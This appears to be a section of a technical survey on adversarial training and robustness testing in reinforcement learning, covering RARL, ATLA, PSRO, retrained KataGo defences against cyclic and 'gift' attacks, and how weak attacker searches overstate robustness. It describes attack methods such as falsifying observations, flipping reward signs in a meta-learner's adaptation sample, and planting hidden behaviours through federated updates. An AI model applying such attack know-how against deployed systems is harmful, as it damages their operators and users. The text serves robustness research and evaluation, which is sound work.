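A fixed deceptive route stops working once the observer retrains on records of past trips. Developers can likewise unfreeze any victim that an adversary has beaten and train it against that adversary. Gleave and colleagues did this with their simulated runner, and new adversaries beat the repaired versions. The obvious next step is to train the victim and the adversary in turn until neither can gain against the other. Researchers have tried versions of this since 2017 with simulated robots, drones and Go programs. The training usually protects a victim from attacks it has already met, but attackers who start again have often found new ones.

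### Pushing a robot during training

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted policies that would still work when a robot left the simulator. Simulators get friction and mass slightly wrong, and these errors affect a robot much as extra forces would. The method, known as RARL, therefore adds an adversary that pushes the robot while it learns. If $\mu$ is the learner's policy and $\nu$ the adversary's, the aim is

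$$\max_\mu\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right],\qquad a^1_t\sim\mu,\quad a^2_t\sim\nu$$

where $r$ is the learner's reward. The algorithm works towards this by alternating:

1. Give both policies random parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the learner for a set number of policy gradient updates.
3. Freeze the learner and train the adversary in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
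4. Return to step 2.

One side is always frozen, so the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This makes the adversary co-adapting but short-sighted.

The adversary's actions differ from the learner's. It pushes the one-legged Hopper on the foot, for example, and HalfCheetah on the torso and both feet. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast with the pole upright. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

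Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts. On the four harder tasks, RARL policies earned more reward on average than ordinary ones, even without disturbances. The best policies of each kind differed less. RARL's best scored higher on Walker (5,854 to 5,418) and HalfCheetah (5,444 to 5,093), and slightly lower on Hopper and Swimmer. RARL policies also performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

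The most relevant test froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies held up better than ordinary ones. But the new adversary could push only in the ways the training adversary had, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds of attack.

### Training against false observations

Zhang and colleagues used the same loop against adversaries that falsify the victim's observations. Their method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), alternates single PPO updates between the victim and the kind of adversary they had developed for SA-RL.

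The adversary knows the true state, but the victim sees only false ones and can't work out where it is from a single observation. Memory helps because the victim can use a series of observations and actions to narrow down the possibilities. In the grid world where slightly false position readings led an optimal policy into traps, a controller with eight memory states removed almost all of the attack's effect. For the simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that served as the observer in the deception experiments.

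They then attacked each finished victim in six ways, using hundreds of adversaries in all, including new ones trained against that victim. The table gives the average reward under the most damaging attack. "Smoothing" is an older method that trains the network to change its actions as little as possible when its observations change slightly. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness.

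| Simulated robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothing | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

The combination did best on every robot, although on Walker its lead over ATLA with memory is far too small to matter. According to the paper's text, ATLA without memory beat smoothing on Hopper and Walker, but by the paper's own figures it did worse on both.

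ATLA alone did badly on Ant, which has by far the largest observations. Zhang and colleagues distinguish weaknesses in the policy, which even a victim without a neural network can have, from oversensitivity in the network. Training against an adversary addresses the policy weaknesses and smoothing addresses the oversensitivity, and a robot with many inputs seems to need both. But when nobody attacked, the combined version earned about 14% less reward than ordinary PPO on Walker and HalfCheetah.

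Training against a weak adversary can leave a victim less robust than no adversarial training. Victims trained with an older method, which used a weaker, gradient-based attack, scored 291 in Hopper and 733 in Walker under the worst attack, both below the undefended victims. The six attacks used to test ATLA did not include PA-AD, which is usually stronger than SA-RL, because Sun and colleagues published it later. The reported results may therefore overstate ATLA's robustness.

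According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), earlier methods that alternated between training two policies also took twice as many training steps and worked only with algorithms like PPO that can't reuse old experience.

### Why a very strong adversary teaches nothing

An adversary can be too strong to be good practice, as well as too weak. The policy gradient weights each action by its advantage. If the adversary knocks the robot over whatever the robot does, every action earns the same return, so all the advantages are zero and so is the gradient.

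An adversary that is too strong can prevent the learner from learning. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a learner that faced the adversary from the start never earned any reward, so the researchers let it learn basic skills first. Pinto and colleagues also found that very large forces made learning unstable. If the adversary can apply no force, RARL is the same as ordinary training.

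The right attack strength can also vary within a single task. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover even when an adversary hides nearly everything it observes, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long the agent trains. The attack is still useful if another route is nearly as good, because the agent learns to avoid the bridge, but the agent learns nothing if the bridge is the only route.

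Their rule limits the damage an attack can do in each situation, instead of limiting its size. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$ when there is no attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best it can achieve under the worst permitted attack, and $Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)$ the best it can achieve under attack $\xi$. The attack must satisfy

$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q^*(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

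for every state and action. An agent that adapts to the attack can therefore still recover a share $\alpha$ of what the worst attack would take away. Suppose the bridge earns 10 without an attack and nothing under the worst one, while a detour earns 8 and 6. The last two columns show the lowest returns that the rule allows.

| Route | No attack | Worst attack | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
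| Bridge | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Detour | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.6 |

With $\alpha=0.5$ the agent learns to take the detour, and with $\alpha=0.8$ it learns to cross the bridge. Schott and colleagues show that, apart from a small correction, the agent switches to the safer choice when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in the ordinary case. Here the detour gains 6 in the worst case and loses 2 in the ordinary case, so the agent takes it when $\alpha$ is below 0.75.

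In their own grid world, a standard method that plans for the worst case became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. A version using the new rule with $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal. However, if the permitted attacks can destroy all reward everywhere, the rule leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the agent may learn to recover from disturbances but has no reason to prefer safer routes.

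Nobody can calculate these best returns exactly with neural networks, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return at each attack strength and use its predictions to set the strength at every step. They report that intermediate values of $\alpha$ gave robustness across a wide range of attack strengths without hurting ordinary performance, and beat training with a fixed or random strength.

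### Turning the difficulty up and down

A simpler approach is to adjust one setting for the whole task. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) describes a drone that learns to land at sea against an adversary, with a rule meant to keep the adversary's win rate near 30%. The turbulence increases by 5% if the adversary wins less than 20% of a batch of training episodes and decreases by 5% if it wins more than 40%, so doubling or halving the turbulence takes about 14 batches. According to the paper, an adversary without such limits often drifts to physically impossible winds or to no wind at all.

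Some methods only make the attacks stronger as training proceeds. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) raised the strength of attacks on a drone in steps of 0.25, 1 or 2, then tested each version for 100 episodes against a spoofing attack absent from training. The smallest steps gave the highest and steadiest rewards. Larger steps led to overly cautious behaviour, which the paper attributes to sudden changes in the returns that the network has to predict.

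An adversary's skill can also vary separately from its physical strength. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method called QARL, which uses a "temperature" to control how rational the adversary is. At a high temperature the adversary acts almost at random, and lowering the temperature brings it closer to a best response. The paper also describes A2P, which adjusts the strength of the attack according to the learner's current performance.

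*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) draws opponents from a pool and moves towards harder ones as the learner improves. It defines an opponent's difficulty as its win rate against a fixed, rule-based pilot and caps the average difficulty at 0.8. This measure could underrate the opponents that matter most for robustness. The adversary that beat KataGo loses to human amateurs, so a pool sorted by general skill would probably have ranked it among the easiest.

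All these limits are meant to help the learner. If a drone trained against an adversary held to a 30% win rate, an attacker without that limit may still be able to crash it easily, and only a separate test can show whether it can.

### Going round in circles

Even with an adversary of the right strength, alternating training may never settle. Suppose the two sides play rock-paper-scissors and each training phase finds an exact best response. The learner starts with rock, so the adversary learns paper. The learner then switches to scissors, the adversary to rock, the learner to paper, and the adversary to scissors. In the sixth phase the learner returns to rock, and the cycle repeats.

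The learner went from losing every game to winning every game in three successive phases of its training, which could look like progress to an engineer who watched only those phases. But its exploitability never fell, because each version loses every game to the next adversary. Fictitious play avoids this by responding to the average of all past moves, while this loop responds only to the latest policy.

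Small updates don't reliably solve the problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes a trade-off in the length of each phase. If the learner trains for too long against one frozen adversary, it overfits to that adversary, forgets how to handle earlier ones and starts to oscillate. If both sides update almost simultaneously, training is more data-efficient but less stable, because each side's problem keeps changing. The survey says practitioners usually give the adversary more updates per round than the learner. UACER is meant to steady training by combining several networks' estimates of each return. Wu and colleagues report that it beat QARL and other methods on simulated robots, but it does not stop the learner from forgetting an old opponent.

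Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) in 2017. The algorithm deals with forgetting by keeping every policy it has trained. In each round, it plays the policies in its population against each other and records the results in a payoff table. It then solves the table for an equilibrium, which is a mixture of existing policies. Finally, it trains a best response to that mixture and adds the new policy to the population.

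In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO adds paper to a population containing only rock. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between the two is to play paper every time, and PSRO adds the best response, scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat that mixture on average, so PSRO stops. It returns the mixture, whereas the alternating loop would have kept only the last policy.

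Population training is a looser way to pursue the same aim. The learner plays many different opponents during training, so it can't do well by overfitting to one of them. The program that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019 trained this way.

Neither method can include an attack that nobody has found. PSRO's guarantee requires a true best response in every round, and reinforcement learning may not find one in a large game. Each addition also takes a full training run. In matching pennies, rounds based on PSRO cut new exploiters' potential winnings against DUOS by more than half, but the exploiters still won more than they lost.

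### Three defences for a Go program

The most thorough test of retraining used KataGo, the Go program that lost to adversaries that trapped it into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Go seems like a good place to achieve robustness because KataGo is far stronger than any human and the attacker can only make legal moves. The game is also zero-sum, so robustness should not conflict with playing well. Even a beginner can understand the defence, which is to capture the small enemy group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring.

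Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, adds hand-made examples of the attack to the program's training. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. The third replaced the type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

The table shows how often these adversaries won when the victim searched for a given number of visits per move. The last column compares the total computing that went into the adversary, including earlier adversaries it started from, with the total that went into the victim.

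| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | fine-tuned cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | the same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | newer cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | the same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
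| After nine rounds | ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | the same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | the same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | fine-tuned cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using positions based on the cyclic attack as starting points for some of the program's self-play games. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and later a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. This defence reduced the original adversary's win rate to 0%. Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the adversary brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. They don't say how much the victim searched in those games, and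 the results in the table are lower at high visit counts.

In February 2024, Wu responded by adding training positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network. The fine-tuned cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May 2024 network. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of its games at 512 visits, lost all 200 of its games against the May network.

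Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned a cyclic adversary from May 2023 against the May 2024 network, after which it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the victim. The 9% in the table is higher because it includes the adversary's earlier training. They stopped while its win rate was still rising because training against a victim that searches further had come to require a lot of compute.

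In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. The adversary uses the delay to revive a group of stones that had seemed dead. The input to KataGo's network marks moves this rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack works poorly when KataGo searches further, but it shows that training against one class of attack left KataGo vulnerable to at least one other.

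### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence started with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained until its win rate stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. The adversary then trained against the new victim, which searched further as the adversary improved.

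The victims quickly learned to beat the adversaries they trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, each victim could usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one. Tseng and colleagues think the victims did not forget how to beat earlier adversaries because their training data still included games from every previous round. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits.

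Each defence covered little more than the examples used to train it. All nine adversaries captured a ring of stones, but they varied its size and position and the shape of the group inside it. A human who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variation separately.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that was not used in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. The new adversary still found its own cyclic attack, in which the victim connects two parts of its ring when it should be capturing a stone, and then loses the whole ring. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which started from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

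The ninth-round adversary won 59% of games against the victim at 4,096 visits, where the victim might have seemed safe if tested only against these two adversaries. It could also beat the victims from rounds five, six and eight, which may have looked robust because their own adversaries did badly against them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that those weaker adversaries had got stuck refining a poor attack. The original cyclic adversary had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An attack that stops improving is therefore weak evidence that the victim is robust.

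The defence also made KataGo weaker overall. The original network won 66% of its games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's convolutional network builds its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

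"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" tests a transformer trained from scratch on games against itself, so that it could not copy errors from a convolutional program. The transformer plays at an estimated level equal to the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without extra training. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

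The transformer took 563 GPU-days to train, and the adversary took more than four times that in total, including about 410 GPU-days for fine-tuning. The result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause of the weakness, but Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or some other design might remove it. They also mention ResTNet, a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer networks. It handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional program of similar size but remained vulnerable.

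### Repairing an attack and finding the next one

Once developers have an example of an attack, training a defence against it takes little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In the fourth round, the victim learned its defence in 8 GPU-days, while the next adversary took 1,195 to train. A developer who tested only against known attacks would have seen each defence succeed quickly.

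The defences also made some attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, none of the new adversaries won as often against a defended KataGo as the first cyclic adversary had against the original network. Their attacks also became less varied. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because few other shapes still worked. When the victim searched less, however, the defences made attacks only slightly harder, if at all. The separately trained adversary passed a 60% win rate at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat an undefended KataGo.

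Developers could fix each weakness with much less compute than it took to find, but attackers could still find another with a fraction of the compute used to train the program. Developers have to both find and fix the weaknesses, and they can't tell when they have found enough.

Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is self-play, because two copies with the same blind spot are unlikely to explore it. The argument is partly by elimination, since the transformer result made the type of network a less likely cause. It doesn't rule out a more general weakness in how neural networks learn, which they also consider possible. The results of the nine rounds are consistent with both explanations, because the victims saw thousands of lost rings and still failed to learn what the examples had in common.

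The first remedy Tseng and colleagues propose is to find attacks with less computation, so that the victim can train on many more of them. One option is latent adversarial training, which changes the activations inside the victim's network directly, without having to find a sequence of moves that would produce the same effect. They also suggest PSRO, or the method behind DeepNash, a program that learned an approximate equilibrium for the board game Stratego. Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go, so the size of Go's tree alone need not rule out such methods, but they tested neither PSRO nor DeepNash's method in Go.

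They also did not test KataGo's newest networks. In May 2024, the project began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, and attacking it would have required changes to the attack software. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits therefore applies to the strongest network of the older type.

### Defenders that keep adapting

Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still looking for a weakness, so that they have to find it before it changes. Meta-learning is one way to prepare a defender for this, by training it to adapt quickly to whatever attack it meets.

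Researchers have developed this idea in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. Each device trains on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them, without sharing the data itself. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send changes that damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. The server can trim or reject suspicious changes, but any fixed rule works better against some attacks than others, and an attacker who knows the rule can design changes that pass.

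A meta-Stackelberg defence treats the server as the first mover in a Stackelberg game, choosing its policy knowing that attackers will respond. Before deployment, the server trains against many simulated attacks, including some trained by reinforcement learning to respond to its defence. The outer loop tunes the server's starting policy so that a few updates will make it effective against any of them. After deployment, the inner loop makes those updates against the real attack. The method needs a usable signal of how much harm the current attack is doing. It also depends on how well the simulations cover real attacks, so it can fail in the same way as KataGo's training on hand-made positions.

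Adaptation also gives attackers a new target: the small sample of experience that a meta-learned agent uses to adjust to each task. A sampling attack falsifies the rewards in that sample. In MAML, for instance, the inner loop estimates its gradient from a few episodes. If an attacker reverses the sign of every reward in those episodes, the estimated gradient also reverses, and the agent steps in the wrong direction. With so few episodes, the agent has little genuine experience to outweigh the false rewards.

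An attack during meta-training can damage the starting point from which the agent adapts. The agent may then adapt badly to later tasks even when their rewards are genuine. By contrast, a frozen Go program can lose to the same trick repeatedly, but false rewards can't change its policy.

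## Measuring robustness in reinforcement learning when the attacker adapts, 2018–2026

Some of the defended Go programs looked safe because the adversaries trained against them had got stuck, and a later adversary beat them. Any test that relies on a trained attacker can go wrong in this way. If $J(\pi,\nu)$ is the return of a frozen victim $\pi$ against attacker $\nu$, then

$$\min_{\nu'}J(\pi,\nu')\le J(\pi,\nu)$$

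for every attacker the tester might try. The victim's worst case is at least as bad as the worst result so far, and it may be much worse. A weak search therefore makes a defence look strong.

### Broken defences for image classifiers

People who build image classifiers learned this first. To make a classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker usually follows the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, which left the classifier's errors in place but made them hard to find. Some cleaned each image with a step that has no derivative. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran that step as usual but computed the gradient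 as if it left the image unchanged, which was nearly true. This and similar techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

Designers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are built to break a specific defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defences they studied, although almost all of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had given the attack an objective that didn't measure success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than the designers' own and used well-known tools, but no single strategy would have beaten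 all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of test can't be automated.

The problem remains unsolved. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on adversarial examples still works in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. Some defences have a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a certain size can succeed. The proof covers even attacks nobody has tried, but the size limit is typically so small that changes can exceed it and still be invisible to people.

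Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a weak search, most of which follow from the fact that extra power should never hurt an attacker. A search is suspect if a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, if an attacker who sees only outputs beats one who can read the weights, if random guessing succeeds where the gradient fails, or if larger changes to the input don't help. An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak.

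### Measuring exploitability with a trained opponent

In games, testers can report how much a trained opponent gains. Timbers and colleagues call the result approximate exploitability. For a two-player zero-sum game with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, they train a response $\hat b_1$ against a frozen $\pi_2$ and a response $\hat b_2$ against a frozen $\pi_1$. The estimate averages what the two responses earn:

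$$\frac{v_1(\hat b_1,\pi_2)+v_2(\pi_1,\hat b_2)}{2}$$

where $v_i$ is player $i$'s expected return. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can only be too low.

In Leduc poker, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the trained responses found 93% of the exploitability of the agent that had looked less exploitable in ordinary matches than it was. A harder test used a simplified version of no-limit poker and three very bad players whose exact exploitability is known. The table compares the trained response with local best response, an older method that looks only a few moves ahead and relies on a hand-made poker rule. Gains are in big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets), added over both seats.

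| Victim | Exact gain | Trained response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of the possible gain against one of the victims. The hand-made rule assumes that the opponent will always call, so it was ideal against the victim that always called. The larger of the two estimates is close to the true value in every row, which is a good reason to use more than one kind of attack. Timbers and colleagues also saw one of the classifier researchers' warning signs, because local best response sometimes did better with fewer betting options, even though the larger set included them all.

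In chess, the search learned to exploit an early version of an AlphaZero-style program but not versions with at least twice as much training. Those versions were still far from unbeatable, since even the finished program couldn't beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above level 5. Against them, the attacker started from random weights and never won a game, so it had no successes to learn from. Further runs gave similar results. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting the attacker from a network that has already learned from the victim's games against itself.

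*ApproxED* (2023) trains policies to minimize this kind of estimate. The resulting policies might resist exploitation only by the responders used in training, so a fair test would need new ones.

### One defence's best attacker is another's failure

Two studies from September 2026 show how much the attacker's training settings matter for simulated robots. In the first, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained six defences, froze the victims' weights, and attacked each with 432 configurations of PA-AD, a learned attack that falsifies the victim's observations. Each configuration combined settings such as how fast the attacker's networks learn.

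For each defence, they picked out the 5% of configurations that left the victim with the lowest return, which is about 22 of the 432. They then compared these sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$\text{Jaccard}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The score ranges from 0, for sets with nothing in common, to 1, for identical sets. For example, two sets of 22 that share four configurations contain 40 distinct configurations in total and score 0.1. Two sets chosen at random would share about one configuration and score about 0.03.

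The top 22 attacker configurations overlapped little between defences, and Andam and colleagues conclude that testers must tune their attackers separately for each defence. The low overlap is somewhat indirect evidence for this. If a hundred configurations did almost equal damage, chance would decide which of them made the top 22, and the sets could differ even though every strong attacker worked on every defence. A more direct test would measure how much damage the best configuration against one defence does to another.

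The results for different types of attack support the same conclusion. Andam and colleagues also used SA-RL, which learns the false observations directly, and Robust Sarsa. The table shows the victim's returns for the Walker robot, with each figure under an attack measured against the most damaging attacker of that type. PA-ATLA trains the victim against PA-AD adversaries, and Advis, the paper's own method, uses ordinary training episodes to estimate how the policy would do under attack.

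| Defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

Testing PA-ATLA with SA-RL alone would have given a return almost three times as high as its return under Robust Sarsa. Against Advis, however, SA-RL was the most damaging of the three attacks. Returns varied widely, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

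Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots in the main test, though on Walker and Hopper its return was considerably lower than smoothing's when nobody attacked. The ranking is limited because Andam and colleagues tested each defence separately, without the memory and added smoothing that had made ATLA much stronger in earlier work. They also chose which version of each defence to report by running the full set of attacks on several candidates, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. Testing the chosen versions against new attackers would have given a less biased result.

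### How many attackers are enough

Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers against each defence on each robot, while the earlier studies they cite used 30, 50 or 216. Their published settings give 432 combinations for PA-AD, 200 for SA-RL and 144 for Robust Sarsa. The 2,328 attackers are therefore 776 configurations, each run with three random seeds, and 776 is still more than three times the largest earlier number.

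A companion study, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), reports that attacking one method on one robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours: 935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust Sarsa. That is roughly 36 minutes per attacker. Testing eight methods on three robots took about 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the attacks used to choose which versions to report. Robust Sarsa, which took the least computing time of the three attacks, revealed PA-ATLA's weakness on Walker.

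A simple calculation shows what a smaller test can miss. Suppose a share $p$ of all configurations would find a damaging strategy, and the tester tries $n$ of them at random. The chance that every one of them misses it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Configurations tried | Chance of missing the attack if 5% find it | Chance if 1% find it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 90 | 1% | 40% |
| 300 | almost 0% | 5% |

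If $n$ attacker configurations all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the share of configurations that would succeed is below about $3/n$. After thirty failures, almost one configuration in ten could still work.

Andam and colleagues tested random search by attacking PA-ATLA with 7, 14, 28 and 56 randomly chosen configurations of Robust Sarsa. None of these samples produced a stronger attack than the full grid had, although the larger samples came closer.

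The calculation assumes that some configuration works and that the tries are independent. If the method can't find the strategy, $p$ is zero and more tries won't help, as with the repeated chess runs. The calculation also doesn't cover configurations that a tester reuses from another defence, since these aren't random draws.

### Averages and rare disasters

Which defence ranks first can depend on how a tester summarises hundreds of results. Andam and colleagues report how five agents performed against 432 PA-AD configurations. The agent with the best mean and median return collapsed against some attackers, while another agent never collapsed.

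They recommend reporting the lowest return together with conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In reinforcement learning, CVaR often describes the worst episodes, but here it describes the worst attackers. If $R_{(1)}\le R_{(2)}\le\dots\le R_{(N)}$ are the victim's returns against $N$ attackers, sorted from worst to best, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N}R_{(i)}$$

One measure of robustness is the average return against the worst share $\alpha$ of attackers. If policy A earns 5,000 against 98 of 100 attackers and nothing against the other two, while policy B earns 4,000 against all of them, A has the higher average over all attackers, 4,900 to 4,000. With $\alpha = 0.02$, however, A scores 0 and B scores 4,000.

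| Summary | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,900 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 4,500 | 4,000 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 4,000 |

The same reversal occurred on Walker, where Advis did better than smoothing when $\alpha$ was at most 2% and worse above that. Andam and colleagues suggest using a small $\alpha$ where rare failures are unacceptable.

CVaR also depends on which attackers the tester includes. If the tester adds 100 attackers that do no harm, policy A's CVaR for the worst 5% rises from 3,000 to 4,000, although A is no more robust and its lowest return stays at zero. An attacker who can try many configurations will use the most damaging one, so the lowest return measures what that attacker can achieve. CVaR is more informative about an attacker who gets only a few tries.

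### When the victim is still learning

All these tests freeze the victim first. If the victim keeps learning after deployment, a test of a frozen copy can miss an attack even if the search for attacks is perfect.

The three-action game from the regret theory shows how testing a frozen learner can miss an attack. The attacker played one action for 5,000 rounds and earned nothing, then switched and earned 9,900 over the next 5,000. If a tester freezes the learner just before the switch, the frozen copy always plays Left, and both of the attacker's actions earn zero against Left. Even the best possible attacker therefore gains nothing from the copy, while the live learner is about to lose badly. The attack exploits the way the learner updates, and freezing the learner stops those updates.

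The result also depends on when the test ends. If the attacker never changes its second action, the learner switches to Mid soon after round 10,000, and the attacker starts losing 2 a round. The attacker's total profit is zero after 5,000 rounds, 9,900 after 10,000 and zero again after 14,950.

A better test runs the learning algorithm from the beginning, with and without the adversary, and compares the victim's reward over the whole run. The test should also continue after the adversary leaves, because the victim may keep bad habits it learned during the attack.

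Testing an attack over a whole training run takes a lot of compute because each attempt needs a new learner. Even the pole-balancing attack in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* took eight GPU-hours, so trying 776 configurations at that rate would take about 6,200 GPU-hours. Tests on learning victims are therefore likely to cover fewer attackers than tests on fixed victims, which makes a failed attack even weaker evidence of robustness.

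The order of moves is also harder to define. Athalye and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is completely specified, so the attacker moves last. When both sides keep updating, neither moves last unless the tester stops them, and the timing of that stop can determine the result, as it did for the retrained adversary in the pennies game. The number of updates each side makes between the other's updates also matters, although continued updating gave the adversary in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* no advantage.

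An attacker's budget against a learner consists of practice on simulated copies, which may run to millions of lifetimes, and contact with the real victim, which may last a single lifetime. Adding the two together hides how much the attack depends on having a good simulation.

### What a report needs to state

The table lists what a reader needs to know to interpret a robustness result. Most studies of attacks on reinforcement learning omit some of these details or measure them in their own way. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) argue in *RoAd-RL* that robustness claims are hard to reproduce or compare because studies use separate evaluation code with different attack settings, limits and metrics.

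| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the victim's weights can change during the test, and whether it has a memory | Freezing a learner can hide an attack on its updates |
| Who trained last, and how often each side updates | The same two methods can each look dominant at different moments |
| What the attacker can read, query and change | Withholding the weights may stop one attack and not another |
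| Every type of attack and configuration tried, how the tester chose them, and how long each trained | A small or badly tuned search can miss a common weakness |
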